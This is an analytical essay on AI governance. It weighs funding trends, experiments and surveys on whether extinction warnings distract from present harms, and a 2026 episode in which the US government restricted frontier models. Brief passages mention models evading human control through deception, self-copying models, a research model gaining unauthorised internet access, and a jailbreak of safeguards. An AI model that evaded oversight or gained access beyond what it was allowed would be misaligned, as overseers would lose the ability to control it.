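Since then, funding for work on AI's present effects has kept growing. Omidyar Network (2025) and nine other foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI that October. They pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). By "security" they mean such things as driverless cars and automated credit decisions, rather than national defence.

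The coalition's joint fund has started slowly. In May 2026 it awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes one of the larger awards, $3 million for a programme that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. Members also make their own grants. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists $2 million for the AI Now Institute to expand its work on national security.

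Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Neither figure includes government grants, university budgets or AI companies' own research, so the ratio for all funding could be quite different. Still, private money for existential risk has grown much faster than private money for present harms.

Faster growth would count as distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to present harms, which seems unlikely for most of it. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI appears among the bulletin's 11 funders. Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI safety, malaria charities would probably gain more than researchers who study biased software.

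AI safety funding is more likely to affect research on present harms by competing for people. Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to pay higher salaries to attract them. A young computer scientist might well choose a better-paid job testing frontier models over a fellowship on algorithmic discrimination. If many do, research on present harms could lose people even while its grants grow, and grant data would not show the loss.

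## Experiments and surveys: what risk warnings do to public concern, and whom people want in charge

Public concern could shift even if grants do not. A voter who reads that AI might end the world could come to see biased hiring software as a minor issue, and a politician who noticed might drop a bill to address it. Researchers can test the first of these effects by showing people warnings and asking what worries them.

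### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

The most careful test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists in Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance so that readers can check whether they picked out convenient results afterwards.

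One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

| | Date in 2024 | Participants | What they rated |
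|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability of causing each outcome |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | How likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The first question, about how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, mixed up what AI could do with what it will do. Study 2 therefore separated likelihood from impact, and Study 3 repeated all the questions on a larger sample.

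If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should give those harms lower ratings. The table gives the main effects of reading the headlines. An adjusted P value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a result that chance is unlikely to explain. The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses, and without it three or four would probably have met that standard by chance even if all were false.

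| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
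| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of the six meets the significance threshold. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Its P value of 0.051 only just misses the threshold, so it is still some evidence of a fall, but the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 very doubtful but does not rule out a fall of 0.1.

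The impact question may also be a poor measure. Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Human extinction would be worse than a biased hiring program, so some participants may have been rating how much they expected each problem to matter, or may not have taken extinction seriously enough to picture it.

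Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their paper's title. Hoes is also cautious in a University of Zurich release, saying that people who discuss long-term risks do not automatically lose sight of present ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people can worry only so much and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because the participants read only five short items. The questionnaire also reminded them of immediate harms by asking about them. Someone who rates biased software as a serious problem when asked may still never think of it unprompted.

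The experiments also can't show what happens when attention is limited. A participant can rate both kinds of danger highly without having to choose between them, but a legislative committee with one free week can't spend all of it on both superintelligence and workplace surveillance, and an editor can fit only so many stories on the front page. In Study 2 the researchers also asked about support for AI policies, which would bring the evidence a little closer to politics, but the article presents results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

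### Which warnings move people

Two other studies found that people think AI is more likely to cause human extinction after they hear warnings about it. In a 2023 study described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch participants each read a news article or watched a video about the risk, such as a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's warnings. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

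The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the warnings. People who answer a question, watch an alarming video and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The Observatory did not check how long the rise lasted. It also campaigns to make the public aware of existential risk.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same before-and-after design at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in matching surveys before and after.

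Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
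|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern suggests that the argument most affects people hearing it for the first time. Newcomers may lack the knowledge to resist it, or people already familiar with it may simply have taken it into account before. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence.

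The attendees were also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about the end of humanity, and 93% of them already agreed with the wording of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* before it began, compared with 70% of American voters in a national poll in July 2023. The survey had no comparison group, and one of the two people reporting its results was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report more alarm after the talk, though the survey was anonymous.

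Neither study included questions about harms AI already causes, so they can't show whether those harms lost attention. But they support the more modest finding from the Zurich experiments that extinction warnings can make people take extinction more seriously.

That may not lead anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas many would call every message important if they rated them one by one.

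Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six.

This result is only partly encouraging for critics who focus on AI's present harms. Messages about mental health and inequality, which is close to their main concern, also did badly, while messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did moderately well. People seem to have responded to dangers they could easily picture, whether or not those dangers already existed.

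However, three messages are too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", was so unpopular that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Existential risk might have scored higher with better-written messages. The test also ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether even the worst of them would persuade people. Nobody had to sign anything or make a phone call, either.

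The same team cites a larger survey from June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment among important problems. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% worried about jobs and 60% about relationships.

Trippenbach and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction, but they recommend that campaigners talk mainly about jobs and children. Public anger about those could lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce extreme risks. If campaigners follow this advice, money raised to prevent extinction will pay for publicity about present harms, which is the reverse of the distraction claim. The researchers admit that politicians might stop at age limits on chatbots. Some critics may also dislike the harms they study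 being used to advance somebody else's goal, even if they want the resulting laws.

### Whom people want in charge

A person can be very worried about AI and still not want a powerful agency or treaty organisation to control it. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* notes that experts' opinions on AI have made headlines while the public's have received less attention. This is odd, because both sides of the dispute often claim to speak for the public.

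*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. This suggests that fear of AI goes with wanting to restrain companies rather than give them authority, though a survey taken once can't show that the fear came first.

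The most detailed evidence on whom people want to govern AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Support for regulating AI was high in all seven countries, averaging 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Because it is easy to agree that AI needs regulation, they also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features.

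Suppose someone is comparing two proposals for governing AI in policing. In one, technology firms would write national rules to protect people's safety. In the other, government authorities would write international rules to promote innovation. Someone who picks the first might care about safety, trust technology firms or prefer national rules, and we can't tell which from a single choice. But a computer assigned the features at random, and each person judged nine pairs, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Over some 128,000 pairs the other features even out, so if proposals that protect safety are chosen more often than proposals that promote innovation, the difference must come from the objective.

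Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%. Government authorities beat technology firms by only 3 percentage points, and international rules beat national ones by the same margin.

These figures include the pairs, about 43% of the total, in which both proposals had the same objective and so neither objective could win. Without those pairs, safety beat innovation in about 61% of direct contests. By the same calculation, government authorities and international rules each won only between 52% and 53% of the time. So people have a fairly clear view of what AI rules should be for, but are almost evenly split on who should write them.

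Preferences also vary widely among countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives each preference in percentage points, with a minus sign where people leaned the other way.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
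| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

*\* Too small to distinguish reliably from no preference.*

Brazilians slightly preferred firms to government authorities, and South Africans may have too. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where they doubt the state can handle a complex technology. They did not test this explanation, but it is a reason not to assume that people trust public authority equally everywhere.

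China and the United States were the only surveyed countries where people did not favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The gap was largest on warfare, where Chinese respondents strongly favoured national control. These two countries matter most for any treaty on frontier models because the leading developers are there. Either government could still sign one, but it could not cite this survey as evidence of public demand.

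The Indian results are less certain than is usual for a sample of 2,060 people. The online panel there included few people with little schooling, so the survey company gave their answers extra weight. Some respondents counted as much as 17 average ones. Without the weights, the preferences for safety in India and China were statistically significant.

*Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, published in Social Europe, describes a survey by an organisation called Mandate. In that survey, people in English-speaking countries wanted to restrain a technology they already considered harmful, while continental Europeans wanted guardrails around one they had not made up their minds about. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found almost the same preference for safety in Germany and Britain. The two surveys need not conflict, because people can want equally strict rules for different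 reasons.

### What "international" and "safety" meant to the people who answered

None of this shows support for a world AI agency. The experiment's introduction described international regulation as "rules agreed internationally by many countries", which covers both a single treaty organisation and dozens of overlapping agreements, like the environmental ones that Cihon, Maas and Kemp placed near the decentralised end of their spectrum. A Brazilian who chose international rules might still have opposed a central body with inspectors and the power to shut down data centres.

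"Government authorities" is just as broad. It could mean a national licensing agency for frontier models, or labour inspectors, police watchdogs and courts doing their ordinary work. People could choose only between governments and technology firms, so the experiment can't show whether they would prefer an alternative such as a citizens' assembly, a trade union or an Indigenous community with control of its own data.

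"Safety" did not refer to extinction either. In the proposals it meant people's safety against AI harms, and the introductions to the three subjects mentioned lost jobs, biased policing, privacy and weapons that choose their own targets. People might give different answers about who should be in charge of a machine that could escape human control. Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for warfare (5 points) than for the workplace or policing (about 2). They may want wider cooperation when a danger crosses borders, which would help proponents of a treaty.

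The preference for government over firms has another weakness. Compared with the first subject people saw, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third, whichever subjects those were. Since the average was only about 3 points, people must have had hardly any preference when they began. They may have become surer of their views as they thought about the choices, or they may have got into the habit of picking the government.

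Lundgren and Tallberg argue that the major powers' policies do not match what citizens want, and they consider the American approach the worst match. Their case is strong on safety and innovation, but on the other two features it depends on small preferences that vary by country. An American government that kept AI regulation national would not be going against what its public wants.

They also compared people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. The comparison was exploratory and covered well-off professionals rather than ministers or chief executives, but officials and experts mostly come from that group. A body made up of such people could sincerely believe it spoke for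 the public while giving safety less weight than the public would, which is close to what critics fear about narrow epistemic authority. However, this group's bias is towards innovation, whereas the critics complain of alarm about AI.

The survey came before the security incidents and resignations of 2026. The researchers expect opinions to change as people live with the technology, just as opinions of nuclear power changed after accidents.

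### Whether fear makes people accept less democracy

Critics who draw on securitization theory expect fear for humanity's survival to make people accept measures outside ordinary politics. Much of the argument about extinction warnings and democracy depends on this claim, but no published experiment appears to have tested it for AI.

Some existing results come close to it. In a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, participants became more worried about extinction but no more willing to have the military involved in AI development. Support for government regulation of AI was widespread among those whose awareness had grown. This is mildly reassuring, since military control is the sort of exceptional measure the theory covers. But the study had no control group, and people might reject military involvement and still accept an unelected agency with emergency powers.

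In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety, but they differed less from everyone else on who should write the rules. If fear in general pushed people towards central authority, we would expect to see that effect in their answers about who should write the rules. However, the question was about AI's risks to society in general, and the researchers did not try to make anyone more afraid.

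People can also support a drastic policy without supporting an undemocratic way of adopting it. The Americans who told pollsters in 2023 that they would ban advanced AI may have imagined Congress debating the ban and voting on it.

A proper test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show some people headlines about extinction and others equally frightening headlines about present harms, such as faked videos that decide an election. Both groups would then choose between letting an expert agency impose rules at once, with no appeal, and adopting the same rules only after public hearings and a vote. If the readers of extinction headlines chose the agency more often, the critics would have evidence that fear of extinction in particular weakens people's attachment to democracy. If both groups favoured the agency equally, the problem would be fear in general, and campaigners against present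 harms would have to worry about it too.

Even a clear result would apply only to the public. In securitization theory, the audience that has to accept the emergency can be much smaller, perhaps a few hundred legislators and officials, who rarely take part in online experiments.

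## What governments and companies have done in the name of extreme AI risk

The officials and legislators who would have to agree that there is an emergency have been making decisions about AI since 2023, and AI companies have made some too. These decisions test the critics' claim about regulatory authority more directly than surveys do, because they show who gained power, what reason was given, and who could contest it.

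### Rules from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order's definition of a dangerous model reflected the existential-risk argument by including models that could evade human control through deception. But the order gave no official the power to block a model's release, and other parts of it dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

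Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This emergency power lasted less than 15 months, whereas people who fear such powers usually worry that nobody will be able to withdraw them.

Britain's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had invested in many AI companies and had warned in the Financial Times that spring about a race to "God-like AI". By the end of the year the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Hogarth's appointment fits the claim about epistemic authority, since a man who had warned of extreme risk came to lead the body that tells ministers how large the risk is. But the institute doesn't fit the claim about regulatory authority well, because it tests models only with developers' agreement and can't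 block a release.

In February 2025, UK ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A critic could reasonably say that concern about extreme harms had distracted a public body from a present one, bias. But the ministers mostly cited crime, weapons and national security as their reasons.

The European Union's AI Act fits the critics' account less well. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. It bans social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and it sets conditions for software that screens job applicants or helps the police. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for general-purpose models. The law treats any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows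 otherwise. Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law's preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves.

The Commission is the most powerful regulator of the three because it can fine these developers and order them to withdraw a model. But developers can challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, elected legislators wrote its powers in public, and the rules on extreme risk were added to the rules on present harms. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as hiring. It cited competitiveness and unfinished technical standards, which industry had complained about for months, so the delay can be explained without fear of extinction.

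### How the American government took control of new models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump worried that the order could weaken America's technological lead.

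The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the version of the order Trump signed on 2 June. Under it, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs America's electronic spying, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their skill at hacking and other cyber tasks. Trump expressly ruled out treating the scheme as a compulsory licence. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

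PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the scheme as a close copy of Biden's. It went further in one way, because Biden had asked for reports about models and Trump was asking for the models themselves. Legal commentators disagreed on whether it did too much or too little. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) calls the structure sound but argues that it should have been compulsory, while *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the scheme rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

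Ten days after the signing, the scheme began to look much less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which it had just released. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of national security concerns. Access returned on 1 July.

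In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and argued that it exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

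Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. As Lawfare explains, such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The department had often used these letters to stop particular shipments of chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

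The legal grounds were doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, and that Lutnick didn't explain what such users would do with the models. It also doubts that answering someone's questions counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees the model's weights. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to rule on their legality.

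In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The wider release had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step did. Lee (2026), in *The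 US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had reached the same view in June. One forced withdrawal and one request are limited evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But it had just seen a rival forced to withdraw two products, so it could hardly treat the request as optional.

This barely counts as licensing. Applicants for a licence can usually read the conditions, get reasons for a refusal and appeal, and the national licence that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023 could have allowed all three. According to King & Spalding, the White House even denied that it was overseeing AI models, on the ground that doing so would be "government overreach".

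Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, went to court for the text on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether a developer could share a model with a foreign government.

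Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records it withheld. The records total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework and a draft order that discusses the legal authority for it. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving individual users of new models before they had settled the rules for doing so.

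In Conner's worst case, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but under the present arrangements there might be none even if they had. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly and that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and guarantee access to the courts. The libertarian Cato Institute, which usually wants much less regulation than he does, also called on Congress to legislate.

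### Extinction or national security

A few officials gained control of a whole industry's most important products, acted in secret and left almost nobody able to object. These methods are close to what critics of existential-risk arguments predicted, but the officials justified them on grounds other than extinction.

Trump's order refers to "national security considerations" and does not mention human extinction or loss of control. The classified test measures cyber skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as a strategic asset and a means of attack. Officials cited "grave damage to national security" in defending the framework's secrecy.

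The president openly scorned the other reason, and on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Associated Press, September 2026). Less than three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). The name resembles Bostrom's language, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. The president may not have believed what he said in public, and his officials may have been more worried than he was. But he took control of new models in June and kept it after dismissing the danger in September, so his control evidently didn't depend on anyone accepting that danger.

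The details of Lutnick's letter also suggest that he was protecting the nation. A model that might escape human control is just as dangerous when an American uses it, so a rule that lets Americans use it but keeps it from a Canadian researcher makes sense only if the worry is about who gets the advantage. Sears would have recognised this as state security displacing the security of humanity.

Securitization theory only partly explains the episode. The officials named a threat and took an extraordinary step, but they didn't have to win over an audience, because Congress had already passed the export-control law in 2018. Powers left over from an earlier security scare can be used in a new one without officials having to make the case to the public again.

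O'Sullivan could rightly reply that these events began with a company's warning, Anthropic's about Mythos. This shows that warnings can shift authority, but here it shifted to the government, and Anthropic lost two products for 18 days.

### Companies that stop themselves

AI companies justified some of their actions in the autumn of 2026 by the risk of losing control of AI. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had announced a shorter list of restrictions in August, when it stopped some of its training for two weeks. In late September it also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI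 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time for security and alignment. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay.

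These decisions are the clearest example of private authority in the record. OpenAI decided what counted as a failure, how long to stop and when it was safe to start again. No court or regulator had to approve, and members of the public who thought 11 days was too short had no formal way to object. Outsiders have much more at stake when a company resumes than when it pauses.

AI developers have always been free to decide when to train a model, so companies did not gain this power by warning about extinction. The warnings may help them keep it if legislators conclude that responsible companies are already handling the problem. OpenAI now requires a written, evidence-based safety argument for its models, which is sensible, but the rule is voluntary and OpenAI can drop it.

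### The capture argument and the lobbying record

Critics often suspect that AI companies want regulation for commercial reasons. The economist George Stigler gave the general argument in 1971. A rule can make or cost a few companies a fortune, so they pay lawyers and lobbyists to shape it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to get involved. The regulator also depends on those companies for information. Rules can keep out competitors too. If complying costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half.

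If warnings of extinction are part of such a strategy, we would expect the largest AI companies to campaign for binding rules, those rules to burden small developers most, and officials to consult the large companies in private.

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The next year, his company, OpenAI, opposed California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered the largest models whether or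 not anyone used them in risky settings. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which counts against the view that it protects large companies from small ones.

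Anthropic, the partial exception, gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments and endorsed SB 53. Someone who suspects regulatory capture could say that Anthropic could easily afford the paperwork and would have to change little, because it already published most of what SB 53 requires. Its support is therefore weak evidence of either good faith or strategy.

The industry has spent heavily to prevent rules on AI. Large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on the 2026 midterm elections against candidates who favoured strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action.

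Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the industry's groups did poorly in those elections and the pro-safety groups did well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and that Democrats won by wide margins for other reasons, so neither side's spending may have mattered much. The two best-known companies to warn of extinction had money on opposite sides. That matters more to the capture argument than the results do, because an industry using fear to obtain a particular kind of law would presumably agree on the law.

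The secret federal framework fits the theory better. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published. A start-up can't prepare for a review if only its larger rivals have read the rules. However, Allen describes the framework as covering only models whose developers keep the code private, so many open-source developers may not need to follow it yet.

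The large companies were not pleased either. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation. The first company to suffer, Anthropic, was one of the largest. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards on Anthropic's models before Lutnick wrote his letter. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also makes competing models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, and said the government had relied on its own evaluation. If Jassy's complaint influenced the government, one firm used its access to hurt another. That is a real danger of secret rules, but it is different from an industry capturing its regulator.

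The order postponed in May is probably the clearest example of industry influence in the record, and it weakened the rules. This familiar kind of regulatory capture doesn't require fear of extinction and may be most effective without it.

### Using the warnings against the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

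The bill would centralise regulatory authority more than anything Congress has passed on AI, and it would do so because of extreme risk, as the critics expect. But the companies would lose most from it, Sanders and Casar are among the politicians most hostile to corporate power, and Congress would have to debate the bill in public. Reason objects that the list of traits would cover systems people already use. If so, the new department would have wide discretion over ordinary products, and a future president could use that discretion much as Trump's officials used export controls.

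On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings as evidence (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). When an executive says his product could kill everyone, any plaintiff can use the statement as an admission. O'Sullivan thinks such statements make executives indispensable, but a company's lawyers might well ask them to stop making them.

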